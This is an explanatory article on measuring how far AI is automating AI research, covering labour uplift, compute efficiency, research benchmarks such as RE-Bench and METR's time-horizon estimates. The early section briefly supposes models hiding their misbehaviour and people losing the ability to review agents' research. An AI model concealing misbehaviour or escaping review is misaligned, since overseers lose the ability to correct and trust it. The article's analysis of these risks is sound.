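# Indicators of automated AI research: long tasks, AI-discovered algorithms and compute efficiency

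## What it means for AI to speed up AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems, from choosing research questions to analysing results. AI R&D automation is the use of AI to carry out parts of that work. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine cleverer than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". For decades the idea was only theoretical, but frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, now use their best models to help make the next ones, often before the public has access to them. Much of this help comes from agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps to finish a task, for example by writing and running code.

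Definitions of automated AI research differ on whether it must make AI improve faster. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) counts as automation any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D, so automation speeds up progress by definition. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts only the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process. Whether automation speeds up progress is then a separate question, because a laboratory could hand half its tasks to agents and advance no faster than before.

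Faster AI research would bring forward both the benefits of AI and its dangerous capabilities, including, as Chan and colleagues point out, capabilities that bear on weapons of mass destruction. Laws and retraining would still take about as long as they do today. Safety research might also speed up, since agents can work on it, but it may gain less because it is harder to tell whether a model has become safer than whether it has become more capable, especially if the model hides its misbehaviour. Toner and colleagues also raise a concern about control, because people would have fewer results they can follow and less time to review them if agents did more of the research.

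The answer also matters inside companies, several of which have made automated AI R&D a trigger for stricter safeguards. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one threshold set by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a doubling of the pace of progress with AI as a plausible cause. AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it, and the evaluation organisation METR (2026) faulted an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this.

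### The work in six phases

Much of the argument about automating AI R&D does not describe what the job involves. Forecasters take a quantity that is easy to measure, such as the computation used for new models or the length of task that models can finish, and extrapolate it to the date when they think AI will do research by itself. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) warns against this habit, which it calls streetlighting, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. A score can rise while whole parts of a researcher's job remain unautomated, and nobody would notice without a list of those parts.

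Economists have such a list for the US economy, O\*NET, which breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its entry for computer research scientists is too coarse to help, because the first task, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. So in June 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, proposed its own list of more than sixty tasks in six phases.

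The phases follow a piece of research from start to finish. Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn to program better from training data with fewer near-identical files. The team *decides* to use the month's time and chips on this idea rather than a rival one. It *designs* a test with two small models, alike except that one learns from filtered data. It *builds* the filter and produces the cleaned dataset. It *runs* the experiment, watching both training runs and restarting one when a machine fails. It *analyses* the results to work out whether the gap between the two scores is larger than chance would produce. It then *communicates* the finding in a memo that recommends the filter for the next large model.

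AI's part in the work varies considerably between phases. One example of work in the run phase comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave the problem to Claude, which traced it to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two to three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's own agents by Epoch's phases. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning, which belongs to the deciding phase, remained a minimal fraction of the output.

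Epoch AI also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A 3 means AI does large parts of the task under close direction. The ratings are Epoch AI's judgement, and a rising average would be hard to interpret, since a single task that is hard to automate can matter more than ten that are easy. The list also describes research as people do it, and AI systems that pass on their findings in other ways may not need the memo.

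The filter example involves two kinds of computation, or compute. The small models use experiment compute, the compute used to test whether ideas work. The large model that customers eventually use takes training compute. Engineers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Experiments, training and the agents all need the same scarce chips, so a laboratory that gives more chips to one has fewer for the others.

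### Four quantities that can rise separately

People often conflate what AI could do, what researchers use it for, how much faster researchers work, and how much faster AI progresses. A hypothetical laboratory illustrates how much these four can differ. It has 100 researchers, who together prepare 20 experiments a week, and enough chips to run 20 a week.

Suppose a laboratory gets a new model in January that can complete 60% of its tasks in trials, up from 30% for the old model. Capability has doubled, but researchers still give agents only 10% of tasks because a security rule keeps them out of the main codebase.

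In April the laboratory relaxes the rule, and use rises to 50%. But the agents' code has faults, and the researchers spend the hours they save reading and fixing it, so they still prepare 20 experiments a week. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of human researchers. Here it is 1, the same as if the agents did nothing.

By August the agents make fewer mistakes and the researchers prepare 40 experiments a week, which is a labour uplift of 2. The chips can still run only 20 a week, so the rest have to wait. Unless the researchers get better at picking which 20 to run, they learn no more in a week than they did in January, and the laboratory's models improve no faster than before.

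Estimates for real laboratories show similar gaps. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from the amount of code merged at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI sped up nothing else, the labour uplift is about 2.8. Research also depends on compute, and once Kwa allows for that, the speed-up of R&D as a whole falls to about 1.8. The eightfold rise is a count, but the other two figures rest on assumptions about how labour, code and compute combine. Anthropic thinks even the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The order of the three numbers is more reliable than their sizes. OpenAI likewise expects its overall pace of progress to rise less than its counts of agent use, code and experiments.

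### The chain from capability to progress

A capable model can lead to faster AI progress through several steps. Researchers can use the model in their work, which may raise labour uplift. With enough compute for experiments, the additional labour may produce more discoveries. These discoveries improve compute efficiency by reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance. Compute efficiency and larger training runs together produce overall progress, and researchers can use the resulting better models to repeat the process.

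Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives an economic model of the early part of this chain that applies to any field of research. In the model, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. One bottleneck in AI research is that labour and experiment compute limit each other's value, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and compute is useful only when there are ideas to test (Tadepalli, 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*).

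An improvement that halves the computation needed for the same performance is a compute multiplier of 2. Effective compute, which Cotra treats as the measure of overall capability, is training compute times all the compute multipliers gained since a reference date. If the invented laboratory's training compute grows fourfold a year and its combined multiplier grows twofold, its effective compute grows eightfold a year.

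These later links can fail as well. Suppose the laboratory buys more chips for experiments, clears its queue, and finds twenty improvements a year instead of ten. If the easy ones are gone and each new one saves about 3.5% instead of 7%, the multipliers still compound to roughly a factor of two. Or suppose the multipliers do speed up, to fourfold a year, but the growth of training compute slows to twofold, so effective compute grows eightfold, as it did before.

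Progress can also accelerate without any help from AI. If a laboratory buys chips faster, so that training compute grows 32-fold a year while the multipliers still only double, effective compute grows 64-fold a year. That is eightfold every six months, twice the old pace. Acceleration is the present rate of progress divided by an earlier rate, whatever the cause. Attribution, which means determining how much of an acceleration AI caused, requires separate evidence.

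| Link | What people measure | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores, length of task AI can complete, tests of research judgment | First |
| Use | Agent activity, AI's share of code, tasks that researchers delegate | After capability |
| Labour uplift | Controlled trials, staff surveys, estimates from output | With use or after it |
| Discoveries | Algorithms and training methods that AI found or helped to find | Irregularly |
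| Compute efficiency | Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Late |
| Overall progress | Slope of a capability index, one score per model drawn from many benchmarks | Last |

Indicators can be leading, changing before the event of interest, or lagging, changing after it. For a speedup in AI progress, benchmarks are leading indicators, because a model can do a task before anyone gives it that task at work. Toner and colleagues class evidence from inside companies as lagging, and some of it may lag by a long time. For example, a company could sideline its junior engineers well before its hiring figures change. A steeper slope in a capability index shows up last, because it takes several new models to establish. Discoveries are hard to place in this order, because AI can find one striking algorithm long before discoveries in general come any faster.

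The earliest signals are also the weakest evidence of acceleration. A gain in benchmark score must still pass through every later link in the chain before it speeds up research, and the hypothetical laboratory lost part of the gain at each one. A steeper rise in the index is direct evidence of faster progress, but it appears late and doesn't show what caused it.

### Why the same data support opposite forecasts

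More measurement may not settle the dispute. Toner and colleagues drew their findings from a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, or slower progress and an early plateau. Both groups could readily explain evidence that seemed to contradict their view.

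Models at that time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software around the model and predict that models would catch up quickly once engineers fixed it. The optimists about speed took the growing share of tasks AI could do as evidence for their own view, arguing that each automated task speeds up the automation of the next. The sceptics replied that the first tasks to be automated were unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only meant that AI would sooner reach the harder tasks, where progress would stall.

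These readings rest on different models of how automation proceeds. In the first, AI takes over a growing fraction of the work and the boost to productivity compounds, from perhaps 20% at the start to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. In the second, automation proceeds the same way, but research yields too little for the effort put in, and capabilities level off. The third applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about systems with several bottlenecks. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If 80% of the work is done instantly, the remaining 20% limits the total speedup to a factor of five. In the fourth, called an expanding pie, researchers keep finding that progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

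For a while, all four are compatible with rising benchmark scores and rising use, so those two measures do little to distinguish them. Measures further along the chain differ more. Under Amdahl's law, labour uplift should level off even as agents improve at the tasks they already do. In the variant that fizzles out, uplift can keep rising while compute efficiency fails to keep up. With an expanding pie, researchers' working days would fill with tasks that did not exist a year earlier, a change Toner and colleagues recommend tracking.

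Companies hold most of the data that could distinguish these cases, and they release it voluntarily and incompletely. Even an outside evaluator with unusual access can publish only part of what it sees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

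## Benchmarks of AI research work and why they fall short

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, which lets people compare new models with older ones. Some benchmarks use tasks from AI research, such as making a training program run faster. These benchmarks measure capability, which is the first step in how better models lead to faster progress. Chan and colleagues point out that most of the existing data on AI R&D automation comes from them.

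### How researchers build one

A designer could make a benchmark task from the earlier example, in which a team filtered near-identical files out of its training data. The designer first writes instructions, for example to clean a dataset so that a small model trained on it gets the highest possible programming score. The designer then prepares the environment, which is a computer with the data, the software and a limited amount of compute. An automatic scorer trains the small model on the dataset the agent submits and reports the programming score. Finally, skilled people attempt the task under the same limits to provide a human baseline.

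*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) lists the parts of such a package: a container (a sealed software environment that behaves the same on any machine), the instructions, any evidence the agent receives, a reference solution, and grading criteria that a machine can check. The list does not include a human baseline. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, notes that agent benchmarks rarely have one.

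Turning the project into a benchmark removes two judgments the real team had to make. The team had to decide that duplicate files deserved a month of its time, and then judge whether its result was more than chance. In the benchmark, the designer has already chosen the problem for the agent, and a single score replaces the judgment about the result.

### RE-Bench: agents against experts

Before late 2024, no realistic test of AI research work compared models directly with people. Wijk, Lin and colleagues made this comparison in *RE-Bench*, using seven research engineering environments. In each one, a person or an AI agent gets a starting solution to improve, a machine with one to six H100 chips, and a way to score progress.

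One task is to speed up a training program, and another is to speed up a kernel (a small program that runs directly on the chip). A third is to build a language model from a restricted set of operations, and a fourth is to repair a model with damaged embeddings, the table that turns words into numbers. The remaining three are to use small training runs to predict good settings for a large one, to fine-tune the old language model GPT-2 to answer questions, and to write software that helps a model solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust.

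Raw scores on these tasks have different units, so Wijk and colleagues put them on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. If the starting solution solves 20% of a set of problems and the reference solves 60%, solving 40% scores 0.5 and solving 70% scores 1.25. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, of which 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference, so the tasks were feasible but difficult.

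With two hours per environment, the best agents, built on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Wijk and colleagues got the 32-hour scores by taking the best result from several shorter attempts, so 32 hours of human effort could mean the best of four experts with eight hours each.

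How the agents worked explains much of this pattern. They submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of these scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, and both models wrote a faster kernel than any of the nine experts who tried. When only the best attempt counts, many quick tries give an early advantage. People took longer to start making progress and then kept improving.

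RE-Bench is saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's records of individual runs, lists a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Opus 4.5, its predecessor, had reached 62%.

On the same page, o1-preview has a success rate of about 1%, although agents built on it had outscored experts at two hours in 2024. The two results are compatible because the later 1% figure is the share of runs that pass a fixed mark. An agent that usually fails but sometimes does very well scores much lower on that measure than on one that counts the best of several runs.

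### Other tests, old and new

MLE-bench, which OpenAI researchers released in 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The main score is the share of competitions in which the agent's entry would have won a medal on the original human leaderboard. The best agent at release scored about 17%. In PaperBench, released in 2025, agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a language model grades each attempt against a detailed rubric. The best agent at the time scored about 21%. Both figures describe models that are now several generations old.

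Benchmarks from 2026 come somewhat closer to the work of a frontier laboratory. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) surveys several of them. In PostTrainBench, agents have a fixed time to train small language models further so that they answer questions better. In MLS-Bench, agents devise improvements to the methods used in known machine-learning systems, and their results are compared with those of human experts.

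*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes AIRS-Bench, which goes further by withholding the starting code, so agents need an idea of their own. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst result of any agent tested, and 1 to the best published result. In between, the scale is logarithmic in the distance from a perfect score, because the last few errors are usually the hardest to remove. If the worst agent gets 50% accuracy, the best published method 90%, and a new agent 80%, the new agent scores about 0.57, compared with 0.75 on a linear scale. The score also depends on how badly the worst agent does. If that agent had 20% accuracy instead, the new agent's score would rise to about 0.67 with no change in its work.

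### From rising scores to automated research

Rising benchmark scores show that AI is automating research only if several assumptions hold. The tasks must cover the activities that limit research, and automatic scoring must not favour the kind of task that models train on. Higher scores must also mean that models are more useful, and scores must be low enough for further gains to show.

Before these tests were common, Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI about whether success on such tests would mean that AI could automate research. He showed them two sample tasks. In one, an agent replaces a language model's attention component with a variant that needs less computation, retrains the model and measures the result. In the other, it finds and fixes a timing error in code that runs on the chips. Six of the eight thought that an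 agent able to do such tasks would automate a substantial part of AI R&D, and some of their descriptions implied that it would take over half or more of their working hours. The sceptics thought the tasks too simple, and one estimated that automating the first would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

The two camps mostly agreed about which tasks would be hard for AI, and everyone expected it to automate coding and debugging before planning and interpretation. They disagreed about how valuable it would be to automate only coding and debugging.

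#### Coverage

Engineering takes up most of a project's time. Interviewees said that choosing the research question takes much less, but that a poor choice can waste all the work that follows. Chan and colleagues note that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out activities such as generating and ranking research ideas. The table in *Singularity-Bench* (2026) gives RE-Bench full marks for letting agents make real design choices and build the core parts themselves, but not for realism or coverage of AI development. The paper introduces a competing benchmark, which the table rates well on both.

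Kirgis and colleagues tested agents outside that coverage by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chips for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

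The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and compiling complete manuscripts. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered the question had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors instead. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with hypotheses close to those of the human researchers, then abandoned them after small, weak experiments and left more than half of the money unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

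Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the result fits the sceptics' 2024 objection fairly well, because agents could do the kind of tasks Owen had shown but could not answer the research question. How much this matters for AI progress depends on how much of frontier development needs open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If frontier development consists mostly of improving well-specified measures, such as training speed, the benchmarks cover more of what limits AI progress than the two rejections suggest.

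#### Tasks that suit the training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Benchmark designers also look for answers that a computer can check, so the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are also among the easiest to train on. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

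METR's latest results show that models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on tasks that are easy to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. In one task that required judgement, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving here too, and within a year the newest ones had gone from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it. A benchmark of checkable tasks would have overstated how capable these models are, but it would have correctly shown that they are improving.

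Models may also have seen the answers, a problem known as contamination. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, and Wijk and colleagues published RE-Bench's environments and records of agents solving them. It is hard to tell from a score whether Opus 4.6 learned from that material. One of Owen's interviewees suggested making the debugging test more realistic by using obscure bugs from a programmers' forum, but added that a model might remember the particular example.

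Unpublished questions avoid contamination, and human graders can judge work that no program can score. But human grading is slow and inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Automatic scorers can grade only a narrow range of work, but they grade it consistently.

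#### Scores and usefulness

A benchmark score measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and organises its attempts. A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model. Chance also affects scores. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compared seven research agents on the 18 tasks of the FML-Bench benchmark, with three runs each, and the differences between the leading agents were small relative to the variation between runs. A ranking on such a test is weak evidence of which agent a researcher should use.

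Reliability matters more in research than it does for a best-of-several score. In RE-Bench, the scorer automatically identifies the one good kernel among many bad ones, but in a real project without a scorer, a person has to find it. One of Owen's interviewees described a worse case, in which an agent implements a new method and reports that it failed. The researcher then cannot tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake, and may discard a good idea. Two interviewees wanted tests to examine reliability in depth, for example by grading average performance as well as the best.

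Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real jobs. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that tasks at work depend on other tasks and other people, that goals can change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the difference. He extrapolates from benchmarks the length of task that AI should be able to complete 80% of the time, then compares it with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation is 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Part of that gap could come from the extrapolation rather than the benchmarks, so the ratios are a poor guide to how far any measured score overstates usefulness.

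Even a human baseline can be misleading if the people being tested use AI. In *AppSci-Bench*, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. An agent built on the same model did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead. This comparison shows roughly what a person adds to the model, but not how the model would do against someone working without AI.

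Five of Owen's eight interviewees would have preferred to measure how much more researchers get done with AI tools. The two most optimistic about automation preferred tests of agents, while those who expected AI to remain an assistant wanted to study the researchers using it.

#### Room to improve

Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score, which Lee illustrates with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. Since 2024, all leading models have scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models can't legitimately score much higher, and differences within that range may be noise.

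Tests of research work have been saturating too, and faster. In February, METR (2026) described the expanded task suite behind its time-horizon estimates as nearly saturated. Because few tasks were still hard enough for models to fail, the results began to depend on statistical details. Correcting a single modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and those for older models by less (METR, 2026).

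Anthropic ran into the same limit with the tests it had used to show that its models could not replace a junior researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high for the tests to rule this out, so the company asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher there. They said no and may well have been right, but Anthropic was now relying on its employees' opinions instead of a measurement.

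Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. RE-Bench's 71 attempts took at most 568 hours of expert time. If two people attempted each of fifty 32-hour tasks, the baselines alone would take 3,200 hours. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour. At that rate the baselines would cost $160,000, and experienced researchers are likely to charge more. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money, because few people with the right skills can leave their jobs for a week or more to attempt a test. Models also improve while designers are building the tests. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member doubts that colleagues there can create new software tasks that measure what agents can really do.

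AI might eventually make benchmarks cheaper to create. The agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* carry out the whole process, from the proposal to the grading criteria. But a faulty benchmark is worse than an expensive one, and METR staff's assessment of AI-designed evaluations suggests that people will have to check AI-made benchmarks closely for some time.

### What a score can still establish

Despite these shortcomings, benchmarks are useful as leading indicators, even if they sometimes give warning too early. Automatic scoring makes a test objective, repeatable and easy to scale, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Once the tasks exist, an outsider can run a new model through them within days of its release, whereas trials with working researchers take far longer.

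Benchmarks are better at ruling out automation than at proving it, and Wijk and colleagues designed RE-Bench with this in mind. If agents do much worse than experts with the same time and equipment, they probably cannot take over the experts' work. High scores do not show that they can, because the environments are smaller than real projects, with clearer goals and quicker feedback. In 2024, RE-Bench results supported the conclusion that agents could not yet replace research engineers. Opus 4.6's 97% result removed that support, but it does not show what the model could do in a laboratory.

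A rising score on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and budget, is good evidence that models can do something they could not do before, provided that contamination is unlikely. It is harder to say how much better they have become, since equal steps in score need not be equal steps in ability. Looking at individual tasks instead of the average often helps. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguished between models, while a set of difficult ones still did. The recent gains were concentrated in those difficult tasks, and an average over the whole test would have partly hidden them.

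A flat benchmark score can mean that models have reached the test's ceiling or that they are failing to improve. MMLU scores are flat because models have run out of questions to get right, so the scores can't show whether models are still improving. Epoch AI found a more informative plateau with Earthborne Rangers, a card game that people need many attempts to master. Three leading models played it up to 30 times and were encouraged to take notes, but they hardly improved and stayed far below an expert's 20 points out of 21. Because they had plenty of room to improve, their flat scores point to a real weakness in learning from experience, at least in this game and with this set-up.

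METR now uses benchmarks as one kind of evidence among several. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, including a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, performed strongly on that task, and METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on work with checkable answers. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D.

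## The time horizon: how long a task AI can complete

Percentage scores on different benchmarks have no common unit, so METR ranked tasks by how long they take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has become some of the best-known evidence for rapid AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that people have compared it with Moore's law and with the Keeling Curve, the long record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Unlike carbon dioxide, which instruments measure directly, a time horizon is a statistical estimate, so its meaning depends on how METR calculates it.

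### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks that a computer can score. The first version had 170. Of these, 66 take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench and take about eight hours each. One typical task, which takes people just under an hour, is to work out from examples how data should be converted from one format to another and write a script that does it.

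Next, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks with the same instructions as the agents, and times them. It drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. For tasks without usable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate.

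The agent then attempts every task, typically six to eight times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *p(t)* is the model's chance of success, and *h* and *β* are numbers that METR estimates for each model. METR chooses the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble many others, so a group of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length.

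Take a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 2-hour task is two doublings shorter than 8 hours, so the exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is about 77%. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance is about 23%. The horizon for any other success rate *q* comes from solving the same equation for the task length:

q-horizon = h × 2^(−ln(q/(1 − q))/β)

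For the 80% horizon, ln(0.8/0.2) is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and 8 hours halved 2.3 times is about 1.6 hours. The invented model's 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found.

### Common misreadings

The hours in an 8-hour horizon measure how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. A long list of short jobs does not count as a long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which count as a one-hour task done a thousand times because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

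The 50% success rate also combines consistent failures with occasional ones. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which was close to its horizon at the time. It failed in every run on another third, and its results varied between runs on the rest. Trying again will therefore not help on many tasks near the horizon.

The scale is based on how long tasks take people who know little about the project beforehand, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. Researchers at laboratories know their own code, so they may finish the same tasks much faster. When METR tried a few issues from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. At that ratio, a job that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half.

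A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

A laboratory cannot hand over every job shorter than the horizon, and assuming that it can is perhaps the most consequential misreading of the measure. METR notes that if mistakes are serious and hard to spot, a task may need a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. For the model in the example, the formula gives a 98% horizon of about five minutes. That number would be unreliable, because horizons at such high success rates are hard to measure. Measuring a 99% horizon, for instance, would take around 300 very varied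 tasks in each range of lengths, nearly all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%.

### Doubling times since 2019

The first series covered 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months, and Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

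A doubling time of *d* months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year. Seven months gives a factor of about 3.3. The latest figure, 3.6 months, is about half as long but gives a factor of about 10.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new horizon estimates were lower for older models and higher for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, which slightly changes the estimated trend.

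| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Current trend | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The new set also soon lacked tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues therefore introduced harder tasks, including some that METR expects to take people far longer than anything in the original set. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. The horizon was about an hour in early 2025, so it has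 doubled nearly five times in about 20 months, or about once every four months. The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tasks, but the resulting doubling time is close to the 3.6 months that METR estimates.

The doubling time estimated in November, 3.6 months or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024, so it does not show that growth sped up again during 2026. Since the two estimates use different tasks and models, the safest reading is that horizons have grown considerably faster since 2023 or 2024 than before, at a rate that is still uncertain.

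The November update also included tasks that no program can grade well. Models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is also hard to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher picks a new direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. The 27-hour figure applies to the checkable tasks, so a model with that time horizon may still be unable to judge which projects of that length are worth starting.

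### Uncertain human times

Every time horizon depends on how long the tasks take humans, and these times are rough. By METR's analysis, about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had human timings. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of one task and 10 hours for the hard version.

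Errors like these can make time horizons look too long instead of canceling out. Suppose twenty tasks would each take a typical professional 6 hours, but the recorded times range from 2 to 15 hours. The tasks with the longest recorded times are mostly those whose testers happened to be slow or whose length an expert overestimated. A model that completes them gets credit for 15-hour tasks when it has done 6-hour ones. METR estimates that correcting for this could cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

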